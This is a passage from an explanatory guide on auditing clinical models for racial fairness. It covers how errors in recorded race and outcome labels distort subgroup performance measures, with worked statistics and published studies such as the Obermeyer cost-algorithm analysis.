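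These low overall rates are not evidence that the labels were right, because software can copy a wrong label from visit to visit. Freed and colleagues surveyed parents, also in Michigan, and found far more mismatches than a 7% conflict rate would suggest.

Conflict rates also vary widely between hospitals. *Stability of reported race and ethnicity data over time* reports that nearly one in five patients at American children's hospitals had a change in recorded race or ethnicity, with rates ranging from 3.0% to 55.0% by hospital. Some of those changes improved the record by filling in a blank first entry. A developer should count these separately and exclude patients with only one labelled visit from the denominator, because they have no second label to compare.

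In England, Andrews, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*, checked the family doctors' records of 19.6 million patients. Only 3.1% had an entry that conflicted with their latest one, but the rate depended heavily on the category:

| Latest recorded ethnicity | Patients with any conflicting entry | Patients whose latest entry differs from their most frequent one |
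|---|---|---|
| White | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Asian | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Black | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Other | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| Mixed | 32.2% | 16.0% |

The last column matters because a developer usually has to choose one label per patient. Andrews and colleagues recommend the latest entry, which is faster to compute than the most frequent one and nearly always the same. But for patients in the Mixed and Other categories, using the latest entry instead of the most frequent one changes the group of about one person in six.

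The same choice comes up in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III intensive care dataset, which stores race separately for each admission. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) assigned each of 4,579 heart ultrasound patients their most frequent label. Under that rule, a patient recorded three times as Black and once as Black and White is labeled Black, even if only the Black and White entry came from the patient. It is safer to use a label known to be self-reported when there is one, and to run the audit under both rules to see whether the result changes.

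### Why percentage agreement misleads

Suppose two sources each sort 1,000 patients into "American Indian" or "not American Indian":

| | Source 2: yes | Source 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1: yes | 10 | 10 |
| Source 1: no | 10 | 970 |

The two sources agree on whether a patient is American Indian for 980 of 1,000 patients, or 98%. But each source lists 20 American Indian patients, and only 10 patients appear on both lists. The other 970 agreements are on patients whom neither source lists as American Indian.

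Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

1. Each source says yes for 2% of patients, so by chance both would say yes for 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004 of them.
2. Both would say no for 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9604.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9608.
4. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

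A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each source had put half of the patients in the category and the sources had still disagreed about 20 people, kappa would have been 0.96.

In Blustein's data, overall agreement was 93.7%, but kappa was 0.89 for Black patients, 0.72 for White patients and 0.43 for everyone else. An analyst who saw only the overall figure would probably have trusted all three categories.

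Kappa depends on how common a category is, so comparing kappas from hospitals with different populations can also mislead. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa helps. Positive agreement, which ignores patients whom neither source places in the category, is also useful. In the example it is 2 × 10 ÷ (2 × 10 + 10 + 10), or 50%.

McNemar's test shows whether the errors mostly run in one direction, which kappa doesn't. Suppose the hospital's record lists 60 patients as White whom a second source lists as Asian, and 20 the other way round. The test statistic is (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20), or 20, far above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. Magaña López and colleagues used this test at the National Institutes of Health and found that differences in race ran mostly in one direction among Hispanic patients but not among other patients. The test can't replace kappa, because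 the statistic would be zero if the same 80 disagreements were split evenly.

### Comparing the file with another source

Linking a file to outside records can reveal errors that the hospital repeats at every visit. Andrews and colleagues compared family doctors' records with hospital records, which staff fill in independently. The race labels matched for 93.5% of patients who had both, but for only 34.8% of those in the Mixed category.

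When Ouyang and colleagues linked American primary care records to census answers, 8.0% of the patients with a label in both had labels that didn't match. The share fell to 5.4% when a single race in the health record counted as a match if it was any of the races the patient had reported to the census. The errors were mostly in one direction, with the health records listing 67% of the mismatched patients as White and the census listing 15%.

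Sorting the mismatches by practice suggested a cause. About 125,000 patients were multiracial in the census but had only one race in the health record, and 86% of them came from practices with over 1,000 patients and none recorded as multiracial. Roughly 2% of the linked patients were multiracial in the census, so the chance of finding none in a random 1,000 is far below one in a million. The most likely explanation is a form or program that accepts only one race, which a practice can fix. Similarly, ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the patients listed as Hispanic in the census but not in the health record.

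Race labels can be inconsistent within one organisation if its sites use different forms. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* describes how Maizlish and Herrera compared patients' own answers on paper charts with the race recorded in a clinic group's computer system. Agreement was 87% overall and ranged from 74% to 95% by clinic, mainly because the clinics used different forms.

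Some mismatch is unavoidable because people's own answers vary. Ouyang and colleagues compared 270,230 people's answers to the 2020 census with their answers to the American Community Survey and found that 5.1% differed.

### Default values, impossible values and sudden shifts

A default is a value that staff or software enter when they don't know the answer. It is hard to spot because it looks like an ordinary label. In a pilot for an American stroke registry, hospital staff extracted data from patients' charts, and an auditor then extracted the same data. According to *Inter-rater reliability of data elements*, hospital staff tended to enter "White" where the auditor entered "Not documented". The staff had probably seen the patients and judged their race themselves. A developer can repeat this check by searching the records of a few hundred patients labelled White for any document in which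 someone recorded their race.

Some values are impossible or contradict each other. A label may not appear on the hospital's own list, or a patient may be "not Hispanic" in one field and "Mexican" in another. A label of "Middle Eastern or North African" dated ten years before the hospital offered that option means somebody later changed the entry but not the date. Invalid codes are common in pooled data. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* describes an attempt to combine records from 56 institutions, which used ten different schemes and had many categories that followed no standard.

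An empty category can also be a warning. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) presents software that compares each category's share of patients with an expected share. One dataset had no Asian or American Indian patients, although the expected shares were 6.2% and 1.1%. It also had no Pacific Islander patients, but their expected share was only 0.2%, so their absence may mean nothing in a small file. At that rate, the chance of drawing none is 37% among 500 patients and 0.2% among 3,000. The dataset also failed the comparison because 19% of its patients were Black when the expected share was 14%, which could simply reflect the hospital's location. Failed tests of this kind need investigation before anyone treats them as errors.

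Comparing race labels across departments or years can reveal problems that an overall total hides. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) gives the racial mix of MIMIC-IV patients by type of admission. "Other" makes up about 14% of planned admissions and 14% of emergencies, but 43% of the 746 urgent admissions. Staff may have recorded race less carefully for urgent patients, or somebody may have merged "unknown" into "Other" when preparing the data. Either is more plausible than a real threefold difference in the share of patients from unlisted groups. The developer should check the original codes before using the category.

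To check for changes over time, the developer can plot each category's share by month and compare it with something that depends less on the race field, such as patients' languages. If the Asian share halves in the month the hospital changes its software, while requests for Mandarin and Vietnamese interpreters stay level, the drop probably reflects a change in how race is recorded rather than a change in the patients.

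### Race labels taken from doctors' notes

When the race field is blank or doubtful, a doctor's note may still mention the patient's race, language or country of origin. Software can extract this information, but training and testing it requires sentences labelled by people. In *C-REACT*, Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues (2024) published 17,281 such sentences from the MIMIC-III notes of 12,000 patients.

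The collection has two sets of labels. For one, four non-clinician annotators marked the exact words that mention a country, language, race or ethnicity. For the other, ten clinicians assigned race and ethnicity categories to whole sentences. Keeping the two sets separate is useful because a sentence such as "Pt required a Spanish interpreter" states a language, but whether it also justifies the label "Hispanic" is a matter of judgement. A developer who disagrees with the clinicians can apply a different rule to the marked words.

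Researchers check annotation like this with double annotation, in which two people label the same text independently and compare results. The four annotators double-coded sentences and refined their instructions until their agreement, measured by a score called F1, exceeded 0.85. Kappa doesn't suit this task because it requires a count of the phrases that neither person marked, and there is no sensible way to count them. F1 is the same calculation as positive agreement. If one annotator marks 50 mentions of language, the other marks 40, and 36 are the same, F1 is 2 × 36 ÷ (50 + 40), or 0.80.

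All ten clinicians labelled 5,834 of the sentences, including nearly all of those that mention race, ethnicity, language or origin. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues compared each clinician's labels with the majority label of the other nine. In every category with at least 300 sentences, all ten clinicians had a kappa above 0.6, and half were above 0.8. The label that most of the ten chose became the final one. Only one clinician labelled each of the remaining 11,447 sentences, and some of those labels rest on mentions of food, occupation, immigration status or war. The researchers don't consider such mentions evidence of race, but left the labels in the file so that users could decide.

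Agreement between ten clinicians shows that they read a sentence in the same way, but the doctor who wrote it may have recorded the patient's race without asking. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues call this the main limitation of the data. Doctors also mention race more often for some groups than for others, so labels from notes fill gaps in the race field unevenly. It is best to store these labels in a separate column and compare them with the race field, as with any other linked source.

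### How label errors shrink a measured gap

Once a developer has an estimate of how many labels are wrong, the next question is how much that matters for an audit. With two groups, A and B, the answer takes a few lines of algebra. Let a and b be the true results for each group, such as the share of deaths that a model catches. Let p be the share of patients recorded in A who belong there, which is the label's PPV, and q the same share for B. Each recorded group is then a mixture:

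- Result for recorded A = p × a + (1 − p) × b
- Result for recorded B = q × b + (1 − q) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × (a − b)

With perfect labels, p and q are both 1 and the audit measures the whole gap. If p + q = 1, the labels carry no information about race and the measured gap is zero.

The table applies the formula to two files of 100,000 patients. The figures for the larger group use the sensitivity and specificity that Klinger and colleagues found for the label "Black" in a survey of smokers.

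| | Group A is 15% of patients | Group A is 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of the label | 70.9% and 98.8% | 50% and 99.5% |
| Members of A recorded in A | 10,635 | 500 |
| Others recorded in A | 1,020 | 495 |
| p | 91.2% | 50.3% |
| Others recorded in B | 83,980 | 98,505 |
| Members of A recorded in B | 4,365 | 500 |
| q | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Share of the gap that remains | 86% | 50% |
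| A true gap of 15 points appears as | 12.9 points | 7.5 points |

In the smaller group, half of the gap is lost because the record wrongly includes 495 outsiders. The 500 members it misses make the result less precise but barely change the size of the gap. If specificity were 100% and sensitivity still 50%, the audit would show 99.5% of the gap, because 500 people hardly change the average of a group of nearly 100,000. A developer with a limited budget for a small category should therefore check the patients already in it first.

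If p and q are known, dividing the observed gap by (p + q − 1) gives the true gap. The margin of error is divided by the same number, so if p + q − 1 is 0.5, a gap of 7.5 points give or take 5 becomes 15 points give or take 10. Uncertainty about p and q widens the margin further. When the audit measures the share of deaths caught, p and q have to be the values for patients who died, whose labels may be more or less accurate than other patients'.

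Blustein reasoned this way in 1994. The evidence suggested that errors in New York's race labels were unrelated to treatment, so the real racial gaps in access to care were probably larger than published studies had reported.

### When errors are related to the model's performance

The formula assumes that the model works as well for wrongly labelled members of a group as for correctly labelled ones. If it doesn't, the measured gap can grow or reverse.

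Suppose 200 members of A and 1,000 members of B died. The model caught 130 of the deaths in A (65%) and 800 in B (80%), so the true gap is 15 points. The record lists half of the 200 correctly as A and the other half wrongly as B. Each row below divides the 130 caught deaths in A differently between the correctly and wrongly labeled halves.

| Caught among the 100 recorded as A | Caught among the 100 recorded as B | Result for recorded A | Result for recorded B | Apparent gap |
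|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 65% | 78.6% | A is 13.6 points worse |
| 50 | 80 | 50% | 80.0% | A is 30 points worse |
| 85 | 45 | 85% | 76.8% | A is 8.2 points better |

The situation in the last row could easily happen in practice. Regular patients have had many chances to correct their race label, and their long records help the model predict their deaths. Someone who arrives unconscious for a first visit may get both a guessed label and a poor prediction. In the audit, the model would then appear to work better for group A when it actually works worse.

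Label errors in real data follow patterns. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, 36% of patients whose race labels matched in both sources were 65 or older, compared with 22% of those whose labels didn't match. Many models perform differently in older people. More than 20% of patients listed as Pacific Islander in both sources had diabetes, a higher share than among those listed that way in only one.

The outcome can influence the race label. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* compares the race on American death certificates from 1993 with the race that relatives gave. The two differed for only 1.1% of people overall, but for 8.8% of those listed as American Indian on their certificates. The study tested whether officials were more likely to record someone as American Indian after a death from liver cirrhosis, and as Black after a homicide, and concluded that the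 cause of death did affect the label. Someone auditing a model that predicts deaths from liver disease therefore could not assume that such errors are random.

### Testing how wrong an audit could be

Wastvedt and colleagues show how to examine an audit without assuming that label errors are random. Their method is a sensitivity analysis, meaning that it repeats a calculation under different assumptions (this is unrelated to the sensitivity of a label). They designed it for estimated probabilities of race, such as those from BISG, but it also works for ordinary labels if each one is treated as a probability of 1 or 0.

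For the share of a group's deaths that the model misses, the error in the audit is:

error = [(1 − m) × M × e₁ − m × (1 − M) × e₂] ÷ s

- m is the measured share missed in the group.
- M is the share missed among all patients who died.
- s is the group's true share of the deaths.
- e₁ is the average label error among the missed deaths: the share recorded in the group minus the share who belong to it.
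- e₂ is the same figure among the deaths that the model caught.

In the last row of the table above, the model missed 270 of the 1,200 deaths, so M is 0.225. It missed 15 of the 100 recorded as A, so m is 0.15. In fact, 200 of the 1,200 belong in A, so s is 0.167. Among the 270 missed deaths, 15 are recorded as A but 70 belong there, so e₁ is −55 ÷ 270, or −0.204. Among the 930 caught deaths, 85 are recorded as A but 130 belong there, so e₂ is −45 ÷ 930, or −0.048. The formula gives −0.20, so the audit reports that the model missed 15% of deaths in A when it missed 35%.

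Without a survey, nobody knows e₁ and e₂, so the developer chooses a plausible range for each, takes an outside estimate of s, and corrects the result under the most extreme combinations. Repeating this on random resamples of the data also accounts for sampling error. If a gap between two groups remains across the ranges, label errors within them can't explain it.

The range of errors has to suit the size of the group. In Wastvedt and colleagues' simulations, where each group was about half of the population, errors of up to 0.03 in either direction were enough to cover fairly strong links between race and outcome. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, 0.03 would be three times the group's share. Their case study therefore set the error as a percentage of each group's share.

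The case study tested a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, using estimated race. When Wastvedt and colleagues assumed that errors in the race labels were unrelated to errors in the model, some differences in false alarms between groups remained even at high levels of label error. In the worst case, with perfectly correlated errors and group shares wrong by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the audit no longer showed a difference between them.

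Wastvedt and colleagues consider the optimistic assumption reasonable because they see no reason why having a name or address unusual for one's group would be related to osteoporosis. But the assumption may not hold, since BISG makes more mistakes about members of minorities who live in wealthier areas, and wealth could affect whether a woman gets a diagnosis. In the team's simulations, random variation usually mattered more than label error for small groups, so a developer with 8 deaths in a group needs more patients before a more careful correction.

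They also derive a limit on the error that doesn't require guessing e₁ and e₂:

largest possible error = (1 + m) × |1 − recorded deaths in the group ÷ true deaths in the group|

If the record lists 190 of a group's 200 deaths and m is 0.15, the error is at most 1.15 × 0.05, or about 6 percentage points. If it lists only 100 of the 200, the limit is about 58 points, which is too high to be useful.

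The limit holds only if the net label error among missed deaths is no larger than the net error among all deaths. Errors that cancel out break this condition. Suppose the record mislabels 40 of group A's 200 deaths as group B and 40 of group B's deaths as group A, and the model misses 35% of deaths in A and 20% in B regardless of label. The record still lists 200 deaths for A, so the limit is zero, but the audited miss rate for A is 32%, 3 points too low. Offsetting errors of this kind made the VA's total for Black veterans look right. A developer should not rely on the limit just because the totals match.

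### Why a state's accuracy may not apply to one hospital

Each of these corrections needs an estimate of how often labels are wrong, and borrowing one from a large published study is risky, as *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* shows. The paper compares hospital labels with birth certificates, which usually record the mother's own answer, for 727,079 births at 106 Florida hospitals.

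| Category | Sensitivity, whole state | Sensitivity, middle half of hospitals | PPV, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.7% | 85.8% to 95.7% | 89.6% |
| Black | 91.8% | 87.8% to 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Hispanic | 80.8% | 57.7% to 85.7% | 91.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 44.4% to 69.2% | 85.4% |
| American Indian | 28.2% | Too few births | 25.2% |

The median hospital correctly identified 73.6% of its Hispanic mothers, a lower sensitivity than the state figure. A quarter of the hospitals missed at least 42% of theirs. The state figure counts every birth equally, so it mostly reflects hospitals with many Hispanic patients, which probably identify them more accurately.

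The study then recalculated the rate of severe maternal morbidity, meaning life-threatening complications of childbirth, with each set of labels. Statewide, the choice of labels made little difference except for American Indian women, whose rate was 79% higher with the hospital labels. Randomly mixing in White or Asian women would normally lower a high rate, so the increase could mean that the errors were related to complications. With so few American Indian mothers, it could also be chance.

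The hospitals' race labels changed individual hospitals' complication rates for White, Black and Hispanic women, and most often made the Hispanic rate look too low. Only 39 hospitals had enough complications in all three groups for this comparison, so smaller hospitals, where errors would matter most, couldn't be checked.

### What label errors do when race is a model input

When race is an input, wrong labels affect what the model learns as well as its predictions for individual patients.

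Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of everyone else, and race is the model's only input. The developer trains it on the labels from the smaller group above, where about half of the patients recorded as A don't belong there. Among patients recorded as A, the disease rate is 0.503 × 20% + 0.497 × 10%, or 15%, so that is what the model learns. How well it then works depends on the labels at the hospital that uses it:

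| Labels in training | Labels in use | Prediction for patients recorded as A | Their actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone | Equally error-prone | 15% | 15% |
| Error-prone | Accurate | 15% | 20% |
| Accurate | Error-prone | 20% | 15% |

The mismatches in the last two rows can occur even when both hospitals use the same brand of software. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* points out that health systems can adapt the standard race categories for their own purposes.

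The predictions in the first row are right on average, so an audit that uses the same labels would find nothing wrong. But members of group A who are correctly recorded get a predicted risk of 15% instead of 20%, people wrongly recorded as members get 15% instead of 10%, and the half of group A that the record missed gets about 10%, half their true risk. Only a comparison with patients' own answers would reveal these errors. In a model with many inputs, blood tests and other measurements would make up for some of the error, but a developer can't assume that they make up for all of it.

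To test the effect of the conflicting labels described at the start of this section, the developer can run the model twice for each patient who has two different labels, changing only the label. If the recommended treatment changes for many of these patients, their care would depend on which clerk recorded their race.

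## Outcomes and other fields whose errors differ by race

A subgroup audit can mislead even if every race label in a file is correct, because the outcome labels can be wrong. If doctors miss an illness more often in one racial group, the file lists a larger share of that group's sick patients as healthy. A model trained on the file learns to make the same mistakes, and an audit that uses the file's labels counts them as correct predictions.

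### A model that looks equally accurate

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict serious infections. Its test for infection is perfectly accurate, but its software records untested patients as uninfected. Doctors test 90 of the 100 infected patients in group B but only 60 of the 100 in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True infections | 100 | 100 |
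| Infections on record | 60 | 90 |
| Recorded infections that the model flags | 48 | 72 |
| Unrecorded infections that the model flags | 8 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Uninfected patients whom the model flags | 45 | 45 |
| **Share of infections caught, by the record** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Share of infections caught, in truth** | **56%** | **74%** |

The share of all 2,000 predictions that match the record is also the same in both groups, at 93.5%. An auditor would find no gap in either measure, even though the model misses 44% of infections in group A and 26% in group B.

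The true result for a group depends on three numbers:

true share caught = c × r + (1 − c) × u

- c is the sensitivity of the outcome label: the share of true cases that the file records.
- r is the share of recorded cases that the model flags.
- u is the share of unrecorded cases that the model flags.

For group A, this gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. An ordinary audit measures only r.

One figure in this audit would differ between the groups. Of the flagged patients, 48% in group A have a recorded infection, compared with 61% in group B. The hospital might wrongly conclude that the model raises too many false alarms for group A and make it less sensitive for those patients. In fact, 8 of the 53 apparent false alarms in group A are real infections that nobody tested for.

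### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a misleading outcome label is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

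The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an audit based on costs would have found little wrong. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes their lower use of care largely to barriers to access. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the proportion of automatically enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

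They also trained new models on the same data with different outcome labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The study could count only diagnosed conditions. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the real difference in health was larger than the study found.

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review from October 2026, still treats the study as a classic case of both "selection bias and proxy bias". Only "proxy bias" fits well, because the main problem was what the label measured, while selection bias comes from which patients enter a dataset. A developer can look for proxy bias by writing down what the model is supposed to predict, then comparing the chosen label with a more direct measure, such as blood pressure or organ damage, among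 patients of each race with the same score.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Some outcomes appear in the data only if a doctor orders a test. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) calls differences in testing rates between patient groups "disparate censorship". These differences distort outcome labels because developers often label untested patients as negative.

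In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared laboratory testing of Black and White adults in two emergency departments, one in Michigan and one in Boston. The Boston visits came from MIMIC-IV, a dataset many developers use to train models. The researchers paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, which is a nurse's rating of urgency. The paired sample included 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

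| Test | White patients tested, Boston | Black patients tested, Boston | White minus Black, Boston | White minus Black, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture (bloodstream infection) | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

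In Boston, the gap in blood count testing was 9.1 points before matching, so most of it came from differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency. The remaining gaps are small, but some matter more than their size in points suggests. A 0.9-point difference in blood cultures means that Black patients were about 8% less likely to get one. White patients were less likely to get a troponin test, so a file could be missing more heart attacks among them. A developer therefore has to check the specific test behind each outcome.

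Triage scores may be biased, since nurses could rate the same symptoms as less urgent in Black patients, but Chang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis without the scores. The low match rate is a more serious limit. In Boston, only 51% of Black patients' visits and 19% of White patients' visits had a match, so the results may not hold for patients with unusual complaints.

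A testing gap also doesn't show which group has the worse labels. If the extra cultures for White patients went to people with almost no chance of infection, they would have found few infections, and the labels would be about equally complete in both groups. The share of tests that come back positive is a clue. If 12% of cultures are positive in Black patients and 8% in White patients, doctors may be waiting for stronger signs of infection before they test Black patients. That difference is worth investigating, but it isn't proof, because the two groups may come to hospital with different illnesses.

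How researchers choose patients can hide the same problem. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) examined variation in lactate tests among intensive care patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, a standard definition of sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). Those criteria depend partly on test results, so a study limited to patients who meet them can miss people whose sepsis nobody tested for.

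### Correcting for unequal testing

One response is to train only on tested patients, whose labels are reliable. This discards data, and the model may work badly for the kinds of patients whom doctors rarely test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that keeps everyone:

1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of getting a test, from medical details and race.
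3. Replace the label "healthy" for each untested patient with the disease model's estimated probability of disease.
4. Retrain the disease model on all patients, with a penalty that lowers the estimate for untested patients who had a high chance of getting a test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 4 counteracts the bias because it lowers estimates least for the patients whom doctors seldom test. Suppose the disease model gives two untested patients each a 40% probability of disease. After one round, the formula's best estimate for each patient alone falls to about 30% for the one who had a 90% chance of getting a test, but only to 39% for the one who had a 10% chance.

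Chang and Wiens first tried the method on simulated patients. In one setting, doctors tested one group twice as often as the other, although the disease was half as common in the group tested more. The method's median C-statistic was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients did better, at 0.815, but had a larger worst-case gap in performance between the groups.

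They then used the records of 5,301 Black and White intensive care patients to predict sepsis. About 90% had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. In the main comparison, the method's median C-statistic was 0.620, close to the 0.633 for a model trained on the full labels. Three of the eight alternative methods had smaller gaps between Black and White patients, though one of them predicted worse than chance.

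The results are promising, but the testing bias was artificial, and a C-statistic of 0.62 is low. The method also assumes that, among patients with the same medical details, race affects who gets tested but not who has the disease. That assumption fails if, for example, crowded housing raises one group's risk of infection and the patients' records don't include housing. The method also can't learn about kinds of patients that doctors never test. A developer could use it as a second estimate alongside a model trained on tested patients, and investigate when the two rank many patients differently.

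### Missed diagnoses in image labels

Labels for medical images can also contain missed diagnoses. According to *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups, and that good overall performance can hide such a bias.

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker tested how models pick up this kind of bias. They used five datasets of skin photographs, eye images and chest X-rays, and divided the patients in each into two groups by sex, age, race or skin type. They randomly changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to "no disease". They then trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on original labels.

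The damage from the altered labels depended on how easily a model could tell the two groups apart. Jones and colleagues measured this by training separate models to predict the group from the image. Those models' C-statistic ranged from 0.64 for sex in one set of eye images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. For White and non-White patients in two sets of chest X-rays, it was 0.94 and 0.95. When the C-statistic was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above that, accuracy tended to fall more for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

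If a model can recognise the mislabelled group, it can learn a separate rule that gives less weight to visible signs of disease in that group. Otherwise, it has to learn one rule from all patients. With two groups of equal size and disease rate, only 12.5% of all positive cases are mislabelled, and the correct labels from the other group outweigh them.

Chest X-rays are therefore risky when label errors differ by race. Jones and colleagues also found that when images contained more information about the patient's group, models trained on altered labels encoded more of it. They found no significant link for models trained on the original labels.

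An audit can also miss the bias when the model can't tell the groups apart. If the bias makes predictions worse, it does so equally for both groups, so comparing them shows no gap.

The experiment made its errors random, which is an important simplification because real doctors are more likely to miss faint or early signs of disease. A model trained on doctors' labels might recognise advanced disease in every group but miss early disease in one. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that the original labels may already have contained missed diagnoses.

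### Predictors that mean less for some patients

A model's input fields can also be less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide whom to screen. Family history records are less reliable for Black patients, partly because past barriers to care left their relatives' cancers undiagnosed.

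Suppose that 10% of White patients and 10% of Black patients have a family history, but that it is recorded for 90% of the White patients who have one and only 50% of the Black patients who do. Among patients with no family history on file, 1.1% of White patients and 5.3% of Black patients actually have one, a nearly fivefold difference. A model that treats a blank the same way for both groups will underestimate the Black patients' risk.

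MDedge's *Race Adjustments in Algorithms Boost CRC Risk Prediction* describes how Zink and colleagues used data from the Southern Community Cohort Study to compare models of 10-year cancer risk with and without race. Including race improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the group with the highest predicted risk. Better family histories might achieve the same without using race. A developer can at least store "no family history", "unknown" and "not asked" as separate answers and compare their frequency by race.

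A record may also be incomplete because the patient went elsewhere for care. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, linked hospital records, mostly from Florida, to insurance claims, which also list visits to other providers. For each patient, they averaged the share of outpatient visits and the share of hospital stays that appeared in the hospital records. They called continuity "high" if this average was at least 20%, a low threshold that only about a quarter of the patients with diabetes met.

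A diabetes model trained on high-continuity patients had a C-statistic of 0.90 for similar patients and 0.57 for low-continuity patients, which is little better than chance. Huang and colleagues warn that this could harm minority patients, who they say make up most of the people with incomplete records. But in their own data, continuity was high for 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Black patients with diabetes, and for only 20% of White patients. They suggest that the claims data from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, may explain this. A developer should measure continuity by race rather than assume which group has less complete records.

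The same study shows how much an audit can depend on the outcome label. Huang and colleagues defined diabetes in three ways and calculated the share of patients without diabetes whom each model wrongly flagged:

| Definition of diabetes | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes alone | 7.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| Diagnosis code and a prescription | 8.9% | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| Diagnosis code and a high blood sugar test | 5.9% | 4.9% | 1.1% |

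With diagnosis codes alone, the model falsely flagged Black patients more than twice as often as White patients. With the blood test, it falsely flagged White patients about five times as often as Black patients. The second result contradicts Huang and colleagues' statement that false alarms were consistently more common for Black and Hispanic patients.

The definitions also selected different patients, 24,043 with the first and 4,092 with the third, so the reversal may not come from the labels alone. The comparison patients had no diabetes code, but some may have had undiagnosed diabetes, so a "false alarm" could be a correct prediction. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that the blood test's usual cutoff may overdiagnose diabetes in Black patients. A developer should run the audit with at least two definitions of the outcome and treat a gap that changes direction between them as unresolved.

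### Having experts review a sample

A developer can estimate the sensitivity of an outcome label by asking clinicians to review patients' records again and comparing their conclusions with the labels in the file. The reviewers should not see the patient's race, the existing label or the model's prediction. At least two should review each case independently.

As with a survey of race labels, the sample must also cover patients outside the recorded category, in this case those whom the file lists as healthy. In the infection example, 940 patients in group A have no recorded infection, and 40 of them are infected. A random sample of 100 would contain about four of those infections, too few for a useful estimate. It is more efficient to review a larger share of the patients whom the model flagged:

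| Patients in group A with no recorded infection | In file | Reviewed | Infections found | Estimated infections in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 53 | 53 | 8 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 887 | 300 | 11 | 33 |

Adding the 60 recorded infections gives an estimated total of 101, so the label's sensitivity is 60 ÷ 101, or 59%. The plausible range is wide, roughly 52% to 70%. The review also shows that the model flagged 8 of the about 41 unrecorded infections, which gives the missing number u in the earlier formula. The developer then repeats the review for group B.

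This works well for images, because a radiologist can read the same scan again. For this reason, Jones and colleagues want future datasets to include labels from several readers. It works less well for laboratory tests, because reviewers can't see the result of a test that nobody ordered. They can look for later evidence, such as a return visit with a confirmed infection, but they will miss patients who go to another hospital. The most reliable solution is to test a random sample of new patients regardless of their symptoms, if the test is safe and the patients agree.

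### Software that flags likely errors

Reviewing records is slow, so developers may use software to find suspicious labels. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates how much changing each training label would affect the model's errors for a chosen group. It ranks the labels by this effect so a person can check the most influential ones first. The method was better at finding labels whose correction would help the group than alternatives that considered only the model's overall error. The improvement ranged from 10% to 40%.

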